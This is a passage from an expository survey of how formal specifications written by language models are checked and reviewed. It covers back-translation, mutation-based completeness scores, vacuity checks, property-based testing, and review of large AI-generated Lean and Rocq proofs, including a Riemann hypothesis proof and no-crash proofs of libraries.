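Critics also worry that a natural-sounding sentence will hide the difference between "always" and "at some point", or between "every" and "some". In an example from Ye and Yin, the translation made the difference clear. A projector blind was required to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the formula used F instead of G. The back-translation read that the blind is closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", and one correction fixed the formula.

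Another of their examples supports the critics. It requires the hazard lights to start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an automatic emergency call. After several corrections from a simulated user, the automated judge accepted a formula with one rule for the switch and one for the call. The back-translation sounds complete because it states that both rules must hold. But as Ye and Yin print the formula, it has no G in front, so it applies only at the very start of a run.

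A translator could reduce this risk by always using set phrases, such as "at every moment" for G and "at least once" for F, and by stating when a formula applies only at the start. The claimcheck results give little idea of how often such errors go undetected, because only 92 of the 1,380 faulty pairs change "for all" to "there exists", too few to have much effect on the averages.

### Wrong translations

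The translator can be wrong. In one of Ye and Yin's runs, the first formula correctly required a battery to charge faster whenever solar generation was greater than demand. The translator rendered "greater than" as "not equal to" in all ten rounds, so the simulated user kept rejecting a correct formula. This wasted effort but didn't produce a wrong specification. The opposite mistake, making a wrong formula look correct, is more dangerous. Mehandru and colleagues note that translating a text back can hide an error by repairing it. A model that saw the name `remove_front` might do this by describing the removal of the first element, even if the specification didn't require it.

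Defenders reply that translating into English is the easier direction, because the formula already contains every number, condition and time limit. Amster and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Wu and others that a language model translated Isabelle into English far more reliably than English into Isabelle. In Ye and Yin's test on 400 specifications, three models compared back-translations with requirements, and their majority verdict matched the experts' 398 times. One of the two errors was a false approval, caused by a sentence in which the grouping of "and" and "or" was ambiguous.

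Fixed rules would have avoided the "not equal to" mistake, or at least repeated it so consistently that an engineer could find and correct it once. Using a different model as the translator may also help, although different models can make the same errors. For a specification where a mistake would be serious, a reviewer could read the back-translation and also judge a few concrete cases computed from the formula. These cases do not depend on the translator's wording, so they can reveal faults that are not apparent in the English.

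## Machine checks made before a person is asked

A computer can detect some faults in a specification without information about what the user wanted, and others if it has a few examples of correct outputs. Running these checks first keeps reviewers from spending time on obviously broken specifications.

### Scoring a specification with tests

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turns soundness and completeness into measurements. Both need a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a right output. A specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a program mutates the right outputs to make wrong ones and counts how many of them the specification rejects:

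completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

Lahiri's tool tries up to five wrong outputs per test. It might flip "true" to "false", add a small number to an integer, or add or drop one element of a list. It then uses the Dafny verifier, without running any code, to try to prove that each output satisfies the specification, and treats a failed proof as a rejection.

### The common-elements specification

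One of the tasks is to find the shared elements of two arrays. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it with two postconditions. This is the core of the first, which applies to every value x:

```
x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The first postcondition requires every value in the result to occur in both arrays, and the second forbids repeated values. Misu and colleagues built the collection of 153 Dafny specifications that contains this one. They reviewed this specification by hand and labelled it "strong", their highest grade.

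The specification is incomplete. The arrow `==>` means "if the left side is true, so is the right side", so the first postcondition restricts what may be in the result but doesn't require anything to be there. A program that always returns an empty list therefore satisfies both postconditions. Changing this arrow to `<==>` fixes the problem by requiring a value to be in the result exactly when it is in both arrays.

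The table shows the effect for the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10.

| Output | Is it right? | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5, 4 | Yes, since the order doesn't matter | Accepted | Accepted |
| 4 | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| Empty list | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| 6 | No | Rejected | Rejected |

Lahiri's tool gave the original specification a completeness score of 0.6 because the specification accepted 4 alone and 5 alone. The score depends heavily on the choice of mutations. If every mutation had added a number to the list 4, 5 instead of dropping one, the specification would have rejected them all and scored 1. The tool also changes only one element at a time, so it could not have tried the empty list on this test.

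### Other labelling errors

Lahiri had checked 64 of the 153 specifications at the time of writing. With a few exceptions, those Misu and colleagues had labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and those labelled "weak" scored below.

The exceptions included two more incomplete specifications with a "strong" label. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so for the list 3, 8 it would accept 100 as well as 5. The other was for removing one array's elements from another, and it had the same one-way arrow as the common-elements specification.

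Three more specifications labelled "strong" failed the soundness check because Misu and colleagues had made mistakes when copying the tests from Python. In one test, they entered 25 instead of 125 as the cube of 5. A failed check therefore shows that the specification and the test disagree, and somebody still has to find out which is wrong.

A verifier can also fail to prove a true statement. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, it has to rule out every possible smaller divisor, and it may stop before finishing. Lahiri reduces this risk by measuring completeness only after the verifier has proved the specification correct for all the right outputs. The remaining proofs are nearly identical to those, so if one fails, the wrong output is the likely reason.

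### Contradictions and vacuity

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, can check a specification without tests. It searches for one case that satisfies the specification and one that violates it. The specification is faulty if the solver proves that no case satisfies it (it is contradictory) or that no case violates it (it is vacuous).

A specification is also vacuous if no input can meet its conditions, because every program then satisfies it. Mathematical statements have the same problem when their assumptions contradict one another, as in the earlier example that required a natural number x to satisfy 3^x = 5.

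*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for this in Lean. It replaces the conclusion of a theorem with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. A statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics, prompted this check. Its back-translation had passed as faithful, but the assumptions about the zeros could not all be true. A comparison like claimcheck's may miss such a fault because each assumption can look reasonable in English.

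Vacuity checks are older than language models. *VerusEval* (2026) cites a method for temporal logic that Beer and colleagues published in 2001. Vacuity checks detect only specifications that guarantee nothing. The common-elements specification would pass because it rejects some outputs and accepts others.

### Verified but vacuous

A program can also pass verification because nobody gave it a postcondition to meet. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide what people loosely call "verified" into three properties, each of which can fail separately. They call these failure surfaces:

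- **Surface A:** the verifier accepts the program and its proof.
- **Surface B:** at least one postcondition refers to a definition in the separate specification file.
- **Surface C:** the specification captures the requirement.

To test surface B, a program searches the postconditions for the names of those definitions, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming tasks, and ran this check on the output. The last two rows of the table are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

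| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
| Had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition referred to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked things such as termination in these programs, but not whether they gave the right result. The original method's prompt probably explains much of this, because its example had no postcondition either. The example listed expected results, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure, not the method.

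The last row doesn't measure vacuity. A useful postcondition written directly in the code fails the surface B check, while a reference to a definition that is always true passes it. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification defines a correct answer as any non-negative number. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass surfaces A and B.

To study surface C, Vempaty and colleagues ran hidden tests on the fully verified Rust programs from their own system, VCG, which enforces the surface B check. On one set of tasks, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%), and on the other, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). A faulty specification could have caused these failures, but so could an error in the Dafny-to-Rust translation or in the tests.

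They then examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs from the second set that had passed the hidden tests. One check turned each postcondition into a small program and ran it on correct and incorrect outputs, and another compared the conditions on the input with a reference. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. Code can be correct even if its specification is too weak to guarantee it, and a later change might then introduce an error without breaking the proof.

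### Symbolic and property-based testing

Lahiri's method is a form of symbolic testing, in which a verifier proves what a specification implies for a given test. Swamy and Lahiri's small tests on the library of textbook algorithms work similarly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng, 2026) reports that symbolic testing takes milliseconds in languages such as Dafny, but that solvers can handle far fewer of the proofs needed in Lean. The same budget allows dozens of tests in Dafny but only three or four in Lean.

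Property-based testing replaces the proof with a search for counterexamples. The programmer states a property, and the computer tries it on many randomly generated values. Programmers have used this method on code since 2000. To apply it to a specification, Feng starts with an input and its intended output and checks three things:

1. The specification covers this input.
2. It accepts the intended output.
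3. It rejects every other output.

The computer can evaluate the first two directly. For the third, it generates alternative outputs and looks for one that the specification accepts. Random outputs are rarely close enough to the right one to expose a fault, so the method also mutates the intended output.

One task in CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming problems in Lean, shows why mutation helps. The program has to convert a number to binary and put "db" at each end, so 0 becomes "db0db". The specification also accepted "db/db", because it converted each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code of "/" is one lower, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives zero where the result would be negative. A random generator would almost never produce a string with "db" at both ends, but changing one character of the right answer soon exposed the fault.

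Another example comes from VERINA, a similar collection of 189 problems, where one task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. Like the search contract in the study by Faria and colleagues, the specification didn't restrict results below −1, so it accepted −2. It also accepted position 0 in an empty list when the number sought was 0, because Lean returns 0 for an element that doesn't exist.

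*Verina* (2025) describes every entry as manually inspected. Property-based testing nevertheless flagged 13 of the 188 VERINA entries tested and 18 of the 104 CLEVER entries that could easily be converted for testing. One of the 18 had a faulty reference program, which computed a running maximum starting from 0 and so gave wrong results on lists that begin with a negative number.

The tests are also quick. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* that they found the 13 faults in VERINA in 9 minutes on a laptop. They also used an AI prover to compare VERINA's specifications with newly generated ones, which took about 8 hours and brought the total to 16 faults.

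A later audit shows how much this testing can miss. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to check all 161 CLEVER entries and found arguably wrong specifications in 80. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all. At least 62 of the 80 entries had not been flagged by property-based testing, although that test left out 57 of CLEVER's entries.

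The third check also assumes that each input has only one right output. In the common-elements task, [4, 5] and [5, 4] are both right, so the check would flag the repaired specification as too weak. Feng suggests letting users define which outputs count as equivalent, but leaves this to future work.

### Tracing clauses to requirements

When a check fails, the language model has to work out which part of the specification to change. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, address this with VeriSpecGen, which keeps a record of the requirement behind each test:

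1. A language model splits the request into small requirements that can each be tested. For "find the most frequent element", these are that the list isn't empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and a rule for ties.
2. The model writes tests for each requirement, including outputs and inputs that the specification should reject.
3. It writes a specification in Lean, with a separate clause for each requirement where possible.
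4. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test. If it can't do either, a language model judges that test.
5. When a test fails, the model receives the requirement linked to it and repairs the relevant clause.
6. Once all the tests pass, the model writes new ones intended to break the specification.

In the example, the first specification accepted 2 as the most frequent element of 1, 2, although the rule for ties excluded it. The failed test was linked to that rule, so the model changed only the clause for ties.

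Ye and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions on VERINA, scoring the results with tests that the system had not seen.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Model judges and revises its own specification | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Tests, but no separate requirements or tracing | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the tests meant to break the specification | 81.0% | 48.9% |
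| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Giving the weaker model failed tests made its results worse overall unless it was also told which requirement they concerned. Tracing could also help human reviewers by showing them one requirement next to its clause and tests, but Ye and colleagues did not try this.

### Building a specification one definition at a time

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) checks a specification while a model is still writing it. One example is a puzzle about a rectangular field with walls in some cells. A bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column, and the program must decide whether one bomb can clear the field and, if so, where to put it.

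Expecto first has the model write the overall definition: if the answer is yes, the chosen cell must be valid and a bomb there must destroy every wall. "Valid cell" and "destroys every wall" are still in ordinary English. The model then defines each term formally, adding further terms if needed.

After each step, an SMT solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still fit the known examples. Suppose the model defines valid cells by counting rows and columns from 0, but one example places the bomb in row 1, column 1 of a single-cell field. The solver finds that no definition of "destroys every wall" could make the specification accept this answer, so the model corrects the mistake before going further. Without examples, the solver checks only for contradictions and vacuity.

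With GPT-4.1-mini, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as the alternatives on two sets of programming problems. On methods from Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults, it produced 3 to 7 times as many correct specifications that could detect a bug.

The standard for "correct" on the programming problems was fairly low. A specification had to accept all the right outputs and reject more than half of the wrong ones. Lee and Heo made the wrong outputs by shuffling right outputs among different inputs, so most would be easier to reject than a near miss, such as "4" when the right output is "4, 5". The common-elements specification might well have counted as correct by this standard.

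### When a model checks a model

The main objection to these filters is that the checks often come from the same kind of model as the specification. VeriSpecGen's expected outputs, for instance, came from a program written by a language model. If the model misreads the request the same way both times, every test will pass. When GPT-4 misread "remove duplicates" in the Dafny collection, Lahiri's soundness check revealed the error because the tests came from people who had meant the other reading.

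Feng and colleagues' system generated specifications and tests for 188 VERINA tasks. Seven faulty specifications got past a language model acting as judge, and property-based testing caught only two of them. Two of the remaining five imposed a rule that the task didn't state, such as how to break ties. The other three were wrong in some edge cases, but all the generated tests happened to satisfy the same wrong conditions.

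By comparison, property-based testing found 13 of the 16 known faults in VERINA's own specifications, using the tests that came with them. This contrast is only weak evidence that a model's tests tend to miss the model's own mistakes, because the seven faults are a very small sample and had already survived one check. They also tended to make specifications too strict, while most of VERINA's faults made them too weak, and property-based testing finds faults of the second kind more easily.

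VCG's failures support the same conclusion. One model wrote both the specification and the code, and Dafny confirmed that they matched, but 11% to 15% of the programs still failed tests from another source. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that some of those failures could have other causes. Ye and colleagues found that having Qwen judge its own specifications made them worse. This shows that a weak model judges its own work poorly, but not that it makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing.

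None of these experiments measures correlation directly. To do that, researchers would need to give the same faulty specifications to several checkers and compare how often they all miss a fault with how often that would happen if their misses were independent. The audit of CLEVER comes closest to a counterexample, because AI agents found dozens of mistakes that its builders had overlooked. But people confirmed only the faults that the agents reported, so the audit cannot show how many faults both the agents and the builders missed.

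Shared errors affect some checks more than others. An SMT solver looking for a contradiction doesn't use the request, so misreading the request can't affect its result. Checks against expected outputs are more vulnerable, because those outputs can reflect the same misreading as the specification. A team can reduce this risk by taking the outputs from existing tests or from examples that the user has approved.

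### What still has to reach a person

The checks differ in how much they need to know about the user's wishes.

| Fault | What the check needs | Can a machine settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or vacuous specification | The specification | Usually, if the solver finishes |
| No postcondition | The program | Yes |
| Rejects a right output | A trusted example | Yes, for that example |
| Accepts a wrong output | A trusted example, and knowledge of which other outputs are also right | Partly |
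| Follows a reading the user didn't intend | The user's intent | No |

The common-elements task shows why the fourth row is marked "partly". A machine can discover that the original specification accepts 4 alone and also 5, 4, but it can't tell from the formula that the first is a fault and the second is harmless. It can ask the user, who will probably answer in seconds.

A person is still needed even when a model lists the possible readings of a description. Besides the 80 faulty entries in CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues found 13 whose descriptions had a valid reading other than the reference specification's. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for up to four readings of each task where it had not already matched the reference. Among the 24 such tasks with a sound reference, it produced a specification that could be proved equivalent to the reference for only 9. Some of the other 15 may have failed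 only because the proof was too hard, but the reading a user wants may still be missing from the model's list.

Filters also make faults rarer among the specifications a person reviews. Suppose a team has 1,000 specifications, of which 85 are faulty, as in VERINA, and a filter removes 13 of every 16 faulty ones without flagging any good ones. The reviewer then sees about one fault in 58 specifications instead of one in 12. Far fewer errors would get through overall, but long runs of good specifications encourage complacency, and the remaining faults are the ones the filter could not detect.

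## Reducing how much has to be reviewed

Filters remove some faulty specifications before a person sees them. Designers can also shorten what the person has to read, for example by stating a condition once instead of repeating it in fifty contracts. The risk is that nobody reviews what the shorter text leaves out.

### A long proof of a short statement

A theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, and a proof checker makes it safe to read only the theorem. Kleppmann points out that the checker is a small, verified program, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it.

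The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI system, Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The statement it proves fits in two lines of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics:

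```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathematicians have long known about the zeros at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is about the others. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so the statement excludes 1.

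### What the Lean and Mathlib communities checked

A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib declared both the statement and the proof correct. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, traces their four criteria to a blog post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written nine days earlier about AI-generated Lean proofs. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof met each one:

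1. **The statement is correct.** It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Community members wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match.
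4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first criterion needs a person to judge what something means. The third ensures that this judgement applies to the theorem the code proves. Without it, a reviewer could approve the right statement in one file while the 17 million lines of code proved a slightly different theorem or redefined the zeta function. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the library's definitions.

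Cornelißen notes that Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the proof, because the statement was already in Mathlib. Using an existing statement removes the temptation to weaken it until it becomes provable.

### Why a wrong definition would matter

The two lines depend on the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is elsewhere in the library. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … For other values of s, the sum has no finite value, so mathematicians extend the function by other means.

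Suppose somebody had defined `riemannZeta` as this sum where it has a value, and as 1 everywhere else. The statement would look the same, but this function is never zero, so the theorem would be vacuous. It would have a short proof and no bearing on Riemann's question. The mistake is like the one in the earlier example where x became a natural number, except that a reader of the theorem would not see it.

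One protection is that other people use Mathlib's definitions, and every theorem that relies on a definition also tests it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. A seriously wrong definition would probably have made some known results like this impossible to prove.

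New definitions and statements have no such history. Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines of formal statements clause by clause and explains that the three about L-functions belong to the release rather than Mathlib. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0.

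If the inequality had included those zeros, the statement would have been false and no proof could have succeeded. An error in the other direction would be harder to notice. A statement that covered only zeros with a real part between 1/4 and 3/4 would be weaker than the actual hypothesis, but a proof of it would still pass every checker. The new statements therefore needed careful review more than the old one did.

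A short statement can still be hard to judge. The specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment were about as long as the Riemann statement, and most participants were bad at judging them. The Riemann statement had the advantage of expert readers and a meaning that mathematicians already agreed on.

### When the trusted text is longer

Proofs about software usually depend on additional text that somebody has to trust. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions.

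The trusted text is about 1/250 the length of the proof, but reading it at 30 seconds per line would still take about 217 hours. The part that describes the processor could be reused for other programs, but reviewers have to judge the part about Signal's security specifically for Signal.

The processor matters because the proofs are about the compiled machine code that actually runs. The alternative is to write a formal model of the source code and prove things about the model, but the model may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which AI systems wrote such models of real systems. The models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the code. In one case, Claude was asked to model a particular program and returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm the program was based on.

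Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that working with machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, and that one description of the machine covers programs in many languages. Keles calls the part that must still be trusted huge, because somebody has to validate the descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

### One property for 123 libraries

Another way to reduce review is to use the same property for many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

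The properties came from existing tests. Fuzz testing runs a program on many generated inputs to find failures. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to part of the library. Whoever wrote it has already decided which functions to call and may have added assertions, which are conditions that must hold at certain points.

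According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often exploit such errors.

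The proofs came to about 180 million lines in the proof language Rocq, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. OpenNET reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in `libexpat`, a library for reading XML files.

This property is easy to validate because it hardly depends on what a particular user wants. People may disagree about what "remove duplicates" means, but almost nobody wants the program to crash. A reviewer can judge the property once instead of 239 times. A mistake in the property or in the description of the machine could undermine all 239 proofs, though one correction would repair the shared text for all of them.

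### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to modelled versions of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. If no entry point calls a library's function for saving files, the proofs do not cover that function. They also do not cover a copy of the library compiled for a laptop with a different kind of processor, because that copy is a different program.

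The larger gap is that a program can be wrong without crashing. A sorting program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the software's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. An assertion can close part of this gap. If a fuzz test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the proof also covers that property.

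OpenNET reports that the project proved much more about one program, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, its published standard. People had already settled what the program should do, so the reviewer only has to check that the formal specification matches the standard.

Theorem's *lf-lean* applies the same idea to a whole type of task, translating programs from Rocq to Lean. A tool reads the original program and generates a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. A person can then review the tool instead of a new theorem for each program. This works because the original program determines what counts as correct, so a valid translation would also keep any mistakes in the original. The approach helps less with a new feature whose behaviour nobody has defined yet.

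### Bugs in verified software

People who hear that software is "verified" may not know which properties were verified. In February 2026 a dispute began over the cryptographic libraries of Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes how Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries, along with a paper called *Verification Theatre*. The firm accuses Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes and blocking its account.

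Cryspen answered a week later with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), which argues that developers need to be precise about what they have verified and should not oversimplify it for a larger audience. Bhargavan maintains that Cryspen always tells its users what it verifies, against which specifications and under which assumptions. But Cryspen had also just started revising its documentation to make this clearer.

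Unless the proof checker is faulty, a vulnerability in a verified library must be in code that has no proof, involve a property that nobody specified, or depend on a false assumption. A reviewer who reads only the specification could miss all of these. An accurate specification may still cover only part of the library.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reported fuzz testing a verified version of zlib written in Lean and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The bug is an example of a false assumption, because the proofs were about the zlib program and assumed the runtime was correct.

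### Class invariants

Programmers can also shorten a specification by stating shared conditions once. In many languages, a class combines data with the functions that work on it. A class invariant is a condition on the data that must hold before and after every public function runs.

Suppose a class stores a set of numbers as a sorted list without duplicates, and has ten functions for adding, removing and combining numbers. Without a class invariant, each function's contract needs two conditions: that the list is sorted and free of duplicates before the function runs, and that it still is afterwards. One class invariant can replace the 20 conditions a reviewer would otherwise have to check.

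The invariant removes repetition from the contracts, but it covers only what the functions have in common. Each contract must still describe what its function is for. For example, a function that is supposed to add a number but instead empties the list still satisfies the invariant, because an empty list is sorted and has no duplicates. The reviewer therefore also needs a contract that requires the number to be in the set afterwards.

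ClassInvGen, a tool for C++, uses a language model to write class invariants as ordinary code, along with test inputs for checking them, so reviewers who know C++ can read the invariants without learning a logical notation. But the model works from the existing code, so an invariant may describe a bug as intended behavior. The completeness scores described earlier can show that an invariant rejects few wrong states, but a person has to decide which states are wrong.

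### Domain-specific languages

A specification can also be shorter if its language is designed for one kind of task. 3DGen uses a language for describing data formats. A compiler turns each description into a parser, the code that reads data in that format, and guarantees that the parser matches the description.

The formal description of a simple format may leave little to review. UDP, which is used to send data over the internet, has a header of four 16-bit numbers: the sender's port, the receiver's port, a length and a checksum. The data follow the header. The length counts both the data and the eight-byte header, so it must be at least 8. A formal description needs about one line for each of these items, while a parser in C also has to handle memory, byte order and truncated packets.

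A mistake in those few lines would still produce a wrong parser. Suppose the description treats the length as covering only the data. For a packet with four bytes of data, the length is 12, so the parser would expect 20 bytes and reject a valid packet of 12. The proof would still succeed, because the parser matches the description.

3DGen helps reviewers by generating test packets, which it can compare against an existing, trusted program. A reviewer can also judge whether a particular packet should be valid. Both checks are easier because 3DGen's specification language is small enough for a computer to analyse. But somebody has to design the language and its compiler first. That effort makes sense for data formats that thousands of programs use, but not for a rule on one company's shopping website.

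### Rules shown inside the application

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small language for people who create web applications with AI and don't read the code. In the main example, a user asks for a promotional code feature in a shopping application. Entering a valid code displays "Discount applied!", but the application neither updates the total on the screen nor saves the discounted total.

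The user can state the missing rule by clicking on parts of the running application and filling in the template "When I take [action], these update: [component]". FlowCheck turns the selection into a formal constraint such as this one:

`P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1`

Here `A` is the click on the "Apply" button, `w` means the application writes a new value to the total, and `r` means the value comes from the promotional code. The 1 means this must happen on every path through the code, and a 0 would mean it must never happen. FlowCheck searches the code for a path that breaks the rule, without running the application. To help users review their rules, it draws dashed lines over the application from each action to its effects.

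Vir and colleagues tested FlowCheck on four applications of about 300 to 900 lines, modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each and had an AI agent introduce errors that broke about half of the constraints. FlowCheck detected all 30 violations with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, given the most detailed of three prompts, found 26, the best result from asking a language model to find the bugs.

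This comparison gave FlowCheck an advantage, because the researchers supplied it with the exact rules that the errors would break, while the language models had to work out for themselves what the applications should do. The result is good evidence that FlowCheck checks rules correctly, but it doesn't show that users would think of the right ones. Vir and colleagues have not yet tested FlowCheck with users, so it is unknown whether the lines and templates make review easier for people who cannot program. They plan to study how easily people can use the language and interpret its results.

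The rules also cover less than they may appear to, because FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not whether the arithmetic is correct. An application that raised the price by 20% instead of lowering it could satisfy the constraint on the total. A reviewer who sees a line from the promotional code to the total might assume that the discount is correct.

AI agents can write the constraints too, but then the user has to judge them. In a trial on the shopping application, Claude wrote 30 to 60 constraints per run. Between 34% and 44% were valid in the language. Most of the invalid ones made sense but contained mistakes such as invented names. Even if an agent fixed those mistakes, the user would have dozens of constraints to approve for one small application.

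### Software with no short specification

Critics object that most software has no equivalent of the Riemann statement. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear purpose and a simple interface, and a user interface to the car's seat, which depends on guidelines, people's demands and taste. Keles thinks software close to the user has some properties that people can state precisely, but no uniform notion of correctness.

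Even software far from the user can require many decisions to specify. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to choose which property matters, such as memory safety or the order in which items leave the queue. They also have to decide whether to assume the computer can run out of memory and which operations other parts of the program can interrupt. A one-line specification of the queue would leave these decisions to whoever wrote the definitions it relies on.

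Before building FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues had three AI coding systems each create and modify four web applications, and found 23 failures. They could fully express and check 11 of these with short rules like the one about the promotional code. For the others, users would need longer rules, a running application or their own judgement. The sample is small and covers only simple applications, but it suggests Keles is right that user-facing software has some precise properties but no complete short specification.

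A short specification can make a review less reliable by seeming to cover everything. If a team replaces a 40-page specification with the single property "never crashes", the review becomes easy but no longer checks whether the software does its job. Keles recommends abandoning the phrase "formally verified software" and always stating which properties of which program have been proved, along with the proof's assumptions. For the sorting program, the statement might include "proved: the output is in order; not proved: the output contains the same items as the input". A reviewer would notice that gap much more easily there than in the formula.

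But someone has to write the list, and they can only include omissions they have thought of. Searching for bugs outside the specification can reveal other omissions. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Each suspected bug gives a person a concrete case to judge, such as a discount that disappears when the page reloads. If the person agrees it is a bug, the team can add a rule against it, so the specification grows only where someone has found a reason to extend it.
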